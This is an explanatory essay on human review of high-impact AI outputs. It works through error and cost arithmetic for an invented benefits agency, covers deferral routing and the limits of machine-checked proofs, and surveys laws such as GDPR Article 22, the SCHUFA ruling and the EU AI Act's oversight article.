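# Human review of high-impact AI outputs: when it is needed, how it fails, and what editing effort reveals

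## What human review of AI output is meant to do

Human review of AI output means a person examines what an AI system has produced and can approve, correct or reject it. Organisations mostly reserve it for high-impact outputs, which can seriously affect someone's health, rights, money, work or safety, or damage a critical system. Examples include a diagnosis, a court filing and a refusal of benefits. Review can happen before or after the output takes effect, and its purpose varies.

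In this invented example, whose numbers are also made up, a benefits agency sends 10,000 letters a month, each telling someone whether they qualify for a payment and how large it will be. An AI system drafts every letter from the case file. A caseworker reads each draft, sometimes corrects it, and approves it before it is mailed.

In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was about to start using a Google tool that reads the record of an unemployment appeal and drafts a ruling. The referee, the official who ran the hearing, must then sign off on the draft. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the human check adds ten to thirty more. The contract calls for a 90% success rate, as judged by state workers. One draft in ten may therefore be wrong when it reaches the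 referee, and the agency is relying on the referee to catch the errors.

### Before use, after use, or while the system runs

In review before use, the caseworker checks the draft before it goes to the claimant. SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, uses a similar process, although its reviewers check other caseworkers' decisions rather than AI drafts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how an experienced colleague rechecks a case before the benefits go out, so that a mistake found then never becomes a wrong payment. In one state, reviewers who looked only at income needed under five minutes per case. Even at five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 letters a month would take about 830 hours, the full working time of five people.

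Reviewing a sample of outputs after use costs less in total, and each review can be much more thorough. The agency picks a share of the letters it has already sent and has someone check them carefully. SNAP does this as well. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances. This comes late for a family that received too little. The reviews mainly serve to estimate how often the whole process goes wrong, including any checks made before payment. From October 2027, the federal government will require states with an estimated payment error rate of 6% or more to pay part of the benefits themselves.

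Someone who supervises a running system watches figures such as the share of refusals and may never read a whole letter. If refusals double overnight, they halt the system or call in someone who can repair it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report from the developer who watches for a decline in the model's performance across many patients. Both oversee the system, but only the radiologist can correct that patient's report in time to help them.

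Writers on human review usually describe the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) offer a usable rule in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can stop or change it. For example, a caseworker is in the loop if a letter waits until they click "approve", and on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless they stop it, even though the screen may look identical in both cases. Some writers add "over the loop" for people who set objectives and look only at aggregate results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours combining all three according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

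Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person to approve every AI decision does not necessarily protect people better than giving a person the power to intervene, and they seem right. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without exercising any judgement, is in the loop but provides no oversight. A well-prepared supervisor who can intervene but need not approve each case may do more good.

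### What the reviewer is for

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from several fields where the human had different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Organisations have inherited all of these expectations and seldom choose among them. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine possible roles, including slowing a system down and preserving jobs. They argue that unless someone says what the human is supposed to do, nobody can judge whether adding the human has improved anything.

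Most people think of human review as a way to find errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and, if they did not reply, to start taking their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is a poor measure of what the reviewers contributed. Still, 44% is a very poor result for a reviewed process. After a class action, the state promised to fix the problem by involving a human in every fraud determination.

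A reviewer may also be there to make value choices. Suppose the rules excuse a missed deadline for "good cause", and a claimant missed it while caring for a dying parent but never phoned to say so. Two conscientious caseworkers could decide this differently because it is a judgement call, meaning that more than one answer is defensible and the answer depends on their values and assumptions. The AI draft might refuse the claim without misreading any documents, and the caseworker might still have good reason to overrule it. Describing that decision as "error correction" would obscure the value choice the caseworker made.

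Human review is also meant to make a person responsible for the decision. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. The arrangement looks fair because she questions the model's outputs and corrects them. Crootof and colleagues similarly say that a person can legitimately answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it.

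Many reviewers have none of these. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver, because the person takes the blame and so protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS John S. McCain, a US Navy destroyer that collided with another ship after its crew lost track of which station was steering. The notice showing which station had control was in type so small that neither helmsman spotted the mix-up. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in these set-ups are often outside the human's control, and warns against laws that make the human a scapegoat.

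Review can also give the affected person a hearing. The strong version of this idea is that a human decision-maker shows respect just by being human. The weaker version, which is easier to defend, is that a human can listen to circumstances missing from the file, give reasons, and change the result when the claimant objects. Nevada's referee hears testimony before the AI drafts anything. The caseworker in the invented agency sees only a file and a draft and never speaks to the claimant, so even a careful review does not give the claimant a hearing. A hearing matters more where later appeals are narrow. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a Nevada district court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own.

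Finally, reviewers produce corrections that others can learn from. Under the Nevada plan, the referee's edits go back to the agency as feedback to investigate. Developers also use approvals and rejections to evaluate models and sometimes to train them. Mitchell and colleagues see a risk in this, because a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour smooth drafts, and the next tired reviewer will find errors even harder to catch.

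One review can serve some of these purposes well and others badly. A caseworker who signs 10,000 letters unread gives the agency someone to blame but finds no errors. Auditors who closely examine 300 letters after posting may learn a lot about the drafting system but do nothing for the claimants whose letters they did not pick. A caseworker who checks every figure against the file will catch wrong amounts, but the claimant with the dying parent still gets no chance to explain. Review that only looks effective on paper may do the most harm. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that when a policy assumes without evidence that oversight works, agencies adopt algorithms with false confidence, and the vendors and officials behind them face less accountability for the harm.

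### Counting the errors that remain

Three rates describe most of what matters for finding errors. The error rate, p, is the share of AI outputs that contain a material error before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those outputs in which the reviewer finds and corrects the error. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. People tend to forget f, but Gaube and colleagues list the inaccuracies and biases that overseers introduce among the ways oversight fails.

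An output can be wrong after review for two reasons. Either it was wrong and the reviewer missed it, which happens to a share p(1 − d) of all outputs, or it was right and the reviewer spoiled it, which happens to a share (1 − p)f. The share of wrong outputs after review is the sum:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose p is 4%, d is 60% and f is 0.5% at the invented agency. Of 10,000 drafts, 400 are wrong. The caseworker fixes 240 of them and misses 160. The caseworker also introduces errors into 48 of the 9,600 correct drafts. The agency therefore sends 208 wrong letters, or 2.08%.

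| Drafts | Number | Changed by the caseworker | Sent as drafted | Wrong when sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| Correct | 9,600 | 48 | 9,552 | 48 |
| All | 10,000 | 288 | 9,712 | 208 |

The review therefore roughly halves the number of wrong letters, which is useful but much less than a claimant would expect from "a human checks everything." The agency's records don't show that 208 letters are still wrong. They show 288 changes and 9,712 approvals, and the 160 missed errors are among the approvals. To estimate how many letters are wrong, the agency would have to recheck a sample of those it sent. The changes are also imperfect material for learning, because 48 of the 288, one in six, made a correct letter wrong.

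Review reduces errors only when it removes more than it adds, which means pd must be larger than (1 − p)f. With the same d and f, the break-even point is an error rate of about 0.83%. Suppose the AI improved until only 50 drafts in 10,000 were wrong. The caseworker would fix 30 of those and introduce errors into about 50 good ones, so the agency would send about 70 wrong letters, compared with 50 without review. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some are worse than others. Review may still be worth having if the caseworker catches wrongful refusals and introduces wrong postcodes.

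A single figure for d can also mislead, because some errors are much easier to see than others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal drafting, treats the rate at which reviewers catch wrong output as the most critical rate, and separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but can find a controlling precedent missing from the draft only by redoing the research. The invented agency's 60% could consist of 300 visible errors, of which the caseworker catches 225, and 100 omissions, of which the caseworker catches 15. Reading the letters more attentively would help with the visible errors but hardly at all with the omissions.

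Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews makes the same distinction. It assumes that an AI tool flags 80% of the errors visible in the case documents and that a reviewer corrects 80% of those flagged, so 64% of the visible errors are corrected. For income from a job the applicant never mentioned, the AI flags nothing. These rates are assumed, not measured. A check in the simulation either corrects an error or leaves it unchanged, which in effect sets f at zero and somewhat overstates the benefit of review.

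### Approval without examination

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on whether they actually check the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself. A caseworker with this bias sees a payment of $412 in the draft and takes it as evidence that $412 is correct. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automated. Some authors call this "quasi-automation".

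Rubber-stamp review is approval without an examination that could have changed the result. A reviewer who does this isn't necessarily lazy, since a caseworker with twenty seconds per letter, or with no access to the file, can do nothing else. Both d and f in the formula are then zero, so all 400 wrong letters go out with human approval.

Editing effort is the work a person does to make an AI draft usable, measured in changes, time or mental effort. It appeals to organisations because their software often records it already, and because heavy correction seems to indicate poor drafts. But these measures can give very different results. A caseworker might spend twenty minutes working out whether a lodger's rent counts as income and then change one digit, or spend two minutes replacing three paragraphs of stiff prose without affecting what anyone receives.

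## Deciding which outputs a person must approve

Few organisations can afford to have a person check every output properly, so they have to choose which ones to review. They should first ask whether a person ought to make the decision even if the AI would make it more accurately. This question comes before cost because a cost comparison can't settle, for example, who ought to decide what counts as a good excuse for missing a deadline. If the decision doesn't have to be a person's, the organisation can compare the harm that review prevents with the cost of the reviewer's time.

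### Should a person decide even if the AI is more accurate?

Many governments have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them, and describes several forms the right could take. People could contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, or opt out and have a person decide from the start. A stricter rule would bar machines from making certain decisions. Contesting probably takes the least reviewer time, since a person hears only the cases in which somebody objects.

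The usual reply to claims of a right to a human decision is that the state owes people a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined four possible grounds for that right and found that none justified it in general. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024).

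The reply is a strong one because less accurate decisions hurt people. Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers, working without AI, got 8% of letters wrong, while the AI got 4% wrong. If the agency kept the AI out, 400 more claimants would get the wrong letter every month. Flint, Michigan, made a similar choice in 2018. Under community pressure, the city stopped using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and let people choose where to look. According to Huq, the people found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

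Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it odd that lawmakers insist most firmly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. In an Oxford Law Blogs post (2024), she proposes that where AI outperforms people, there should be a right to demand it and a duty to deploy it.

All of this assumes that there is a right answer and that someone has compared the AI with people on the same cases. Huq himself limits machine decisions to high-volume work with enough past data to learn from. He would abandon machine evaluation of employees, for example, if no good measure of their job performance existed. The reply is also much weaker against a person who has the final say over an AI draft than against a person working without AI. The invented caseworker's review cuts the share of wrong letters from 4%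 to 2.08%, so claimants get more accurate letters because of it.

One reason to keep the decision with a person is that somebody must answer for it. But a signature is weak evidence that the signer made the decision. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist after the AI has already ranked the candidates and left some out. The recruiter is accountable for a choice that was mostly made before they saw it. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that accountability depends on who is justifying what to whom. By that standard, the official who chose the drafting system and can change its rules is often better placed to answer for a letter than the caseworker who approved it. If the AI is more accurate, the agency can keep it and make that official answer for its errors. Putting a named person in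 charge of every system is therefore a better way to secure accountability than having someone approve every output.

The affected person's claim to reasons and a hearing is harder to dismiss. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons. Police stop people without a written justification, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified, since a claimant may find it more humiliating to have a hurried stranger judge their failings than to receive an impersonal result. Coglianese adds that eBay settles some disputes automatically, and that customers who use the tool are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. That is encouraging, but losing a refund is much less serious than losing the income that pays the rent.

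Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, makes a less obvious objection to the demand for reasons. People who demand reasons usually want an explanation of how the decision was really reached. Cox argues that even honest, competent judges often can't give one, because they are unsure what they ought to do. Suppose a judge thinks one reading of a statute is probably right, but that adopting it would be a grave injustice if it were wrong. She might sensibly choose the other reading. In her written opinion, she would then defend that reading without saying that she thinks it is probably wrong and chose it to avoid the risk of a grave injustice.

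If Cox is right, we can't expect people or machines to give a full and true account of their reasoning. A claimant needs only a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "we counted your lodger's rent as income", and someone who will listen to new facts and can change the result. An AI can write the reason. Having someone who will listen matters most when the file is wrong or incomplete. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

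A right to contest would deal with many such cases with little loss of accuracy, because the AI would still decide the rest. But it wouldn't help people who never respond. Michigan's MIDAS system took money from people who hadn't answered its accusations, some of whom may never have seen them. So before an agency stops someone's income or accuses them of fraud, a human reviewer should try to reach them and hear their side, even if the AI is usually right.

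The case for keeping a decision with a person is strongest when the decision involves a value choice, and critics of a general right to a human decision largely accept this. Huq would keep machines out of "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", and Coglianese makes an exception for fundamental value choices. The argument that AI is more accurate is weak when a case is a judgement call, such as that of the claimant with the dying parent, because there is no single right answer for the AI to reach more often.

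An agency might respond by choosing a value in advance and building it into the system. Cox thinks this can lead to choices that are worse on some moral views and better on none. For example, suppose the agency tells the system to recover overpayments at the lowest cost, and two repayment plans cost the same. One takes the whole sum from next month's payment, and the other spreads it over a year. The system might pick either. A person who was unsure how much hardship should count would still spread the payments, because that plan is at least as good on every view they take seriously. Cox also thinks that fixing one objective ignores the stakes. Even a modest chance that a policy is a serious wrong should count for something, but a system with a single objective gives it no weight.

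This objection applies more strongly to a system that maximises one score than to a language model, which can weigh several considerations if someone describes them. But someone still has to decide which considerations count and how much. If individual caseworkers make every such choice, claimants with the same excuse will get different answers depending on who reads their file. The best arrangement is probably for accountable people to set the general policy in public, and for a person to decide the cases it leaves open.

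At the hypothetical agency, a caseworker decides every "good cause" case and hears the claimant before any payment stops. But the rules give one right answer for how much an eligible claimant should receive, so letters about payment amounts go on to the next step.

### Sorting the remaining outputs

The agency can start with severity, meaning the worst harm a wrong output could plausibly cause anyone it affects. It needs to count the claimant's losses as well as its own, because if it looked only at its own budget, it would record every underpayment as a saving.

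The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. A programmer can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but a nurse can't take back an injection. Even if the agency makes up a missed payment, the money won't return a flat to a claimant who has already been evicted.

Even a reversible error does harm until somebody notices it. A claimant underpaid by $40 a week who complains after two weeks is $80 short. If nobody notices for a year, the shortfall is $2,080. Overpayments probably take longer to notice, since the recipient has less reason to complain, and the agency may then demand the whole sum back at once. Mistakes in a scientific analysis can go unnoticed for years while other researchers build on the result.

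When an AI produces many outputs, one fault can hurt thousands of people, but reading every output takes a lot of staff time. An agency that uses AI to write 10,000 similar letters a month can learn a lot by carefully checking a few hundred, then fix whatever is causing the errors. A company that asks an AI to draft a single merger agreement has no other drafts to learn from, so someone has to read that one in full.

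Finally, automated checks may do part of the reviewer's work. A program can recalculate a payment from the figures in the file or look up whether a cited court case exists. These checks should run before the reviewer sees the output, so that the reviewer can spend their time on what a program can't check. Software companies sort code changes into risk tiers on similar grounds.

Where a statute requires human review, the agency must provide it, even if the sorting suggests that reviewing only a sample would be enough.

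### When review is worth its cost

The three rates from the benefits example can show whether reviewing an output does enough good to justify the expense. Let H be the harm of a wrong output, in dollars. With probability p the draft is wrong, and the reviewer then fixes it with probability d. On average, each review therefore prevents p·d·H of harm. With probability 1 − p the draft is right, and the reviewer then spoils it with probability f, which adds (1 − p)·f·H. Review pays when the difference is larger than its cost per item, c:

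p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·H > c

Suppose a wrong letter does $200 of harm on average, and each review takes five minutes of a caseworker's time, which costs $1.50 at $18 an hour. As before, the caseworker catches 60% of errors and introduces errors into 0.5% of correct letters.

| Error rate | Harm prevented per letter | Harm added per letter | Gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.80 | $0.96 | $3.84 | $2.34 |
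| 2% | $2.40 | $0.98 | $1.42 | −$0.08 |
| 1% | $1.20 | $0.99 | $0.21 | −$1.29 |

At an error rate of 4%, reviewing all 10,000 letters is worth $23,400 a month after paying the caseworkers. At 1%, it loses $12,900 a month. Most of the change comes from the "harm prevented" column, which falls by three quarters. The harm that caseworkers add barely changes, because almost all the letters are correct in both cases and caseworkers introduce errors into the same share of them.

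Solving for p gives the error rate at which review breaks even:

p = (c/H + f) / (d + f)

With these numbers, the break-even point is about 2.07%. It was 0.83% when counting errors alone, and the cost of the caseworker's time accounts for the increase. The agency should recalculate whenever it changes the AI, since a better model may make full review wasteful.

A cheap automatic check can have the same effect. If a program that recalculates payments removes half of the errors, p falls from 4% to 2%, and reading every remaining letter is no longer quite worthwhile. Review might be even less worthwhile than the table shows, because the program would remove the arithmetic errors, which are easy to find, and leave the caseworker with harder ones. As a result, d would probably fall too.

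The formula, like the earlier count of errors, treats every error as equally harmful. If the errors that caseworkers fix are worse than the ones they introduce, the agency should give the two kinds different values of H, and review will look better than it does in the table.

### Why averages can mislead

An average harm of $200 could describe 10,000 letters of about equal importance, or a mix of 500 letters that stop a payment, where an error does $3,000 of harm, and 9,500 routine letters, where an error does about $53. Suppose the mix has a 1% error rate in both groups. The agency should keep reviewing the 500 important letters, because review gains $3.15 on each, more than twice its cost. It should stop reading only the routine letters, although the table's last row would have it stop reviewing altogether.

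Harm from rare catastrophes is harder to estimate because they may never appear in the data. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft discharge instructions, and one draft in 100,000 contains a fatal dose. If the hospital values preventing a death at $10 million, these errors add $100 of expected harm per draft. A review that caught 60% of them would be worth $60 per draft, before counting anything else it found. But if the hospital audited 3,000 drafts to estimate H, there would be a 97% chance that none contained a fatal dose. The hospital would then calculate H from minor errors and might well conclude that review isn't worth its cost.

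A hospital needs to know how often reviewers catch wrong doses, which an overall catch rate doesn't show. It should also ask what could go badly wrong, even if nothing has yet. If a fatal dose is possible, a pharmacist should check every dose, and a program should block any dose above a safe limit.

### Sending only the doubtful outputs to a person

The agency could review only the drafts most likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. The AI handles the cases where its confidence is high and hands over the rest, with a fixed penalty for each case handed over. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off back to Chow's work in 1970.

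The system gives each draft a score, which is meant to be the probability that the draft is correct. The agency tests the scores on old letters for which it knows the right answer. About 90% of the drafts with a score of 90% should be correct. If the scores are far off, the agency has to adjust them before relying on them. It then applies the break-even rule to each draft. Review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2.07%, so any draft with a score below about 97.9% goes to a caseworker and the others are sent without review.

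Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts fall below that line and contain 300 of the 400 errors. The other 8,000 contain the remaining 100.

| | Drafts reviewed | Wrong letters sent | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every draft | 10,000 | 208 | $23,400 |
| Review low-scoring drafts | 2,000 | about 229 | $31,300 |

With a fifth of the work, the agency sends only about 21 more wrong letters. It could use some of the saved time to read the doubtful drafts more carefully, which might well bring the total below 208.

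However, a person won't necessarily do better when confidence in the AI is low. A caseworker may find an applicant's self-employment income just as confusing as the AI does. Methods for "learning to defer" take this into account. The agency collects past cases with the AI's answer, individual caseworkers' answers and the correct answer, and uses them to train a router, a second program that predicts whether the AI and each caseworker are likely to get a new case right. The router then factors in the cost of each caseworker's time and picks the option with the lowest expected cost, which may be leaving the case with the AI.

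*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) distinguishes single-stage methods from two-stage methods, which leave a finished model unchanged and train only the router. Two-stage methods suit an agency that buys its AI from a vendor and cannot retrain it. The paper also addresses the common problem that a few experts are the best choice for most cases. A simple router might send nearly everything to the agency's two best caseworkers and overload them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem of overloaded experts for language models. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer* surveys other recent methods that can route cases to experts who were not in the training data, which would help an agency whose staff change often.

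All of these methods need some sign that a draft may be wrong, and some errors give none. If an applicant never mentioned a job, the draft can match the file perfectly and still be wrong, so its score will be high. Running the model several times and comparing its answers is another way to estimate confidence, but the answers will all agree if the model misreads a rule the same way each time. If the law changes and nobody updates the system, every letter under the new rule could be wrong and still score as high as before.

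In the example, 100 wrong letters go out without anyone reading them. The agency can limit the damage by checking a random sample of the high-scoring drafts to see whether high scores are still as reliable as they were in testing. It should also send the most serious letters to a person, whatever their score.

The World Economic Forum article about the bank manager in Kuala Lumpur also describes radiologists who used an AI tool on over 32,000 scans. They overruled it on about one scan in fifty and were right almost 90% of the time, finding hundreds of confirmed blood clots that the tool had missed. If the hospital had shown them only the scans with low confidence scores, they would have missed any of those clots on scans with high scores. These figures don't show what share of all clots were caught, because they leave out any that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

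### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

For some software, a computer can do much of the checking with certainty. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and then a proof that the program does it. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Formal verification used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

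The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Unlike a fuzz test, which can try only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them up to a stated limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs built from these libraries will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. The article also reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

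Nobody has to read these proofs to trust them. This matters because Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). But as EconoTimes points out, the proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Software proven not to crash could still convert every date to the wrong day or calculate every benefit payment as zero.

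Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that a proof checker does not settle whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the specification describes what people want. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still needed, but their examples are persuasive. In one, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

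Anthropic and Theorem avoid much of this problem by proving properties of the compiled program, the version the processor runs, instead of an AI's description of the source code. Someone still has to trust the model of Linux and the processor.

Checking that the specification is the right one is harder. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language. The correct value is 45. The AI added the condition that x must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another test they cite, the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original.

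People also approve bad specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of programming problems with reference specifications for testing AI-written proofs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. In some cases, two specifications differed because each followed a defensible reading of the task, so a person had to decide which one was wanted.

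A proof therefore replaces some of the reviewer's work and makes the rest more demanding. At the benefits agency, the person who approves the payment calculator's specification needs to know benefits law well enough to notice that the specification counts a lodger's rent when the law doesn't. Besides reading the specification closely, the reviewer can test it on old cases, including some wrong payments, to see whether it accepts the right amounts and rejects the wrong ones.

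### Output types and the review they call for

The examples below assume that no law requires more human review. A hospital or agency with unusually good or bad data on its own error rates might reasonably choose differently.

| Output | What decides the level of review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits letter stating a routine amount | One right answer; easy to correct; a program can recalculate it | Automatic recalculation; a caseworker reads low-scoring drafts and a random sample of the others |
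| Letter stopping a payment or alleging fraud | Severe harm; important facts may be missing from the file | A caseworker hears the claimant and decides before the letter takes effect |
| Decision on whether someone had "good cause" | Depends on values | A caseworker decides; the AI may summarise the file |
| AI reading of a medical scan | A missed finding can be fatal and may surface too late | A radiologist examines every scan |
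| Medication dose in discharge instructions | Rare errors can kill | A program blocks unsafe doses; a pharmacist checks every dose |
| Court filing | A program can look up citations but may miss an absent precedent | Automatic citation check; a lawyer reads the filing and searches for missing authorities |
| Statistical analysis for a scientific paper | Errors may stay hidden while others build on the result | Another researcher reruns the analysis and checks that the method fits the question before publication |
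| Software with a machine-checked proof | The proof covers only the stated property | An engineer and someone who knows the software's purpose approve the specification; tests and code review cover the rest |
| Summary of a routine internal meeting | Little harm; participants can easily correct it | No review before use; participants report mistakes |

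## What laws and AI companies' terms require of human review

Laws and AI companies' terms that require human review differ in when a person must be involved, what that person must do and what authority they must have. One of the best-known requirements, the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, did not yet apply in December 2026.

### What triggers human involvement

Some laws apply when a machine makes most or all of a decision. The most influential is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest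 the result.

A bank could try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by letting a computer decide and having an employee press the last button. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, made this harder in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company gave her the score and a rough description of the method, but kept the weightings secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

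According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the bank's decision. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

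The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", and it concerned a score that one company passed to another. A benefits agency that drafts and approves its own letters is in a different position, but a claimant could try the same reasoning if caseworkers almost never changed the drafts. A high rate of agreement alone would be poor evidence, since the caseworkers in the earlier example do read the drafts and leave 97% unchanged mainly because 96% are already right.

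Article 22 may change because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. The digital-rights network EDRi thought the original proposal would weaken the article. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing article applies until those talks produce a law.

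The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically, provided they inform people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than Article 22's "solely" because it clearly covers decisions that an employee approves by pressing a button without looking.

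California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027, sets a different threshold. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if it "primarily relies" on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might claim that the system's output was only one factor among many. The vague wording is less useful to employers than it could be, because once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

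Other rules depend on what the decision is about. The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including AI in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. Its human oversight duties apply to these systems even if a person makes every final decision. Another California law keeps clinical decisions with licensed healthcare workers (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

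South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sets four impact levels for automated systems, and a department finds its system's level by completing a long, scored questionnaire. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. If the invented benefits agency were a Canadian federal department, it might be able to automate its routine letters but still need a caseworker to decide whether to stop someone's payments.

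In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the memorandum's minimum practices in place. It doesn't bind a state benefits agency or a private company.

### What the person must do

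Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, mostly sets requirements for the company that builds a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The extent of the oversight measures depends on the risk and the context. The article doesn't require a person to approve each output, so an organisation could have its overseer either approve outputs individually ("in the loop") or monitor the system and intervene when needed ("on the loop").

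Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute. Overseers must be in a position "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. A company could arguably meet this modest requirement with a training slide and an on-screen warning, and a caseworker who knows about automation bias can still approve a wrong payment. The article's opening paragraph is stricter because it requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively". A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that overseers notice errors, although the article doesn't specify a test or the share of errors they must catch.

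The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. The recital explaining this rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to the serious consequences of a wrong match. Under the recital, both people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

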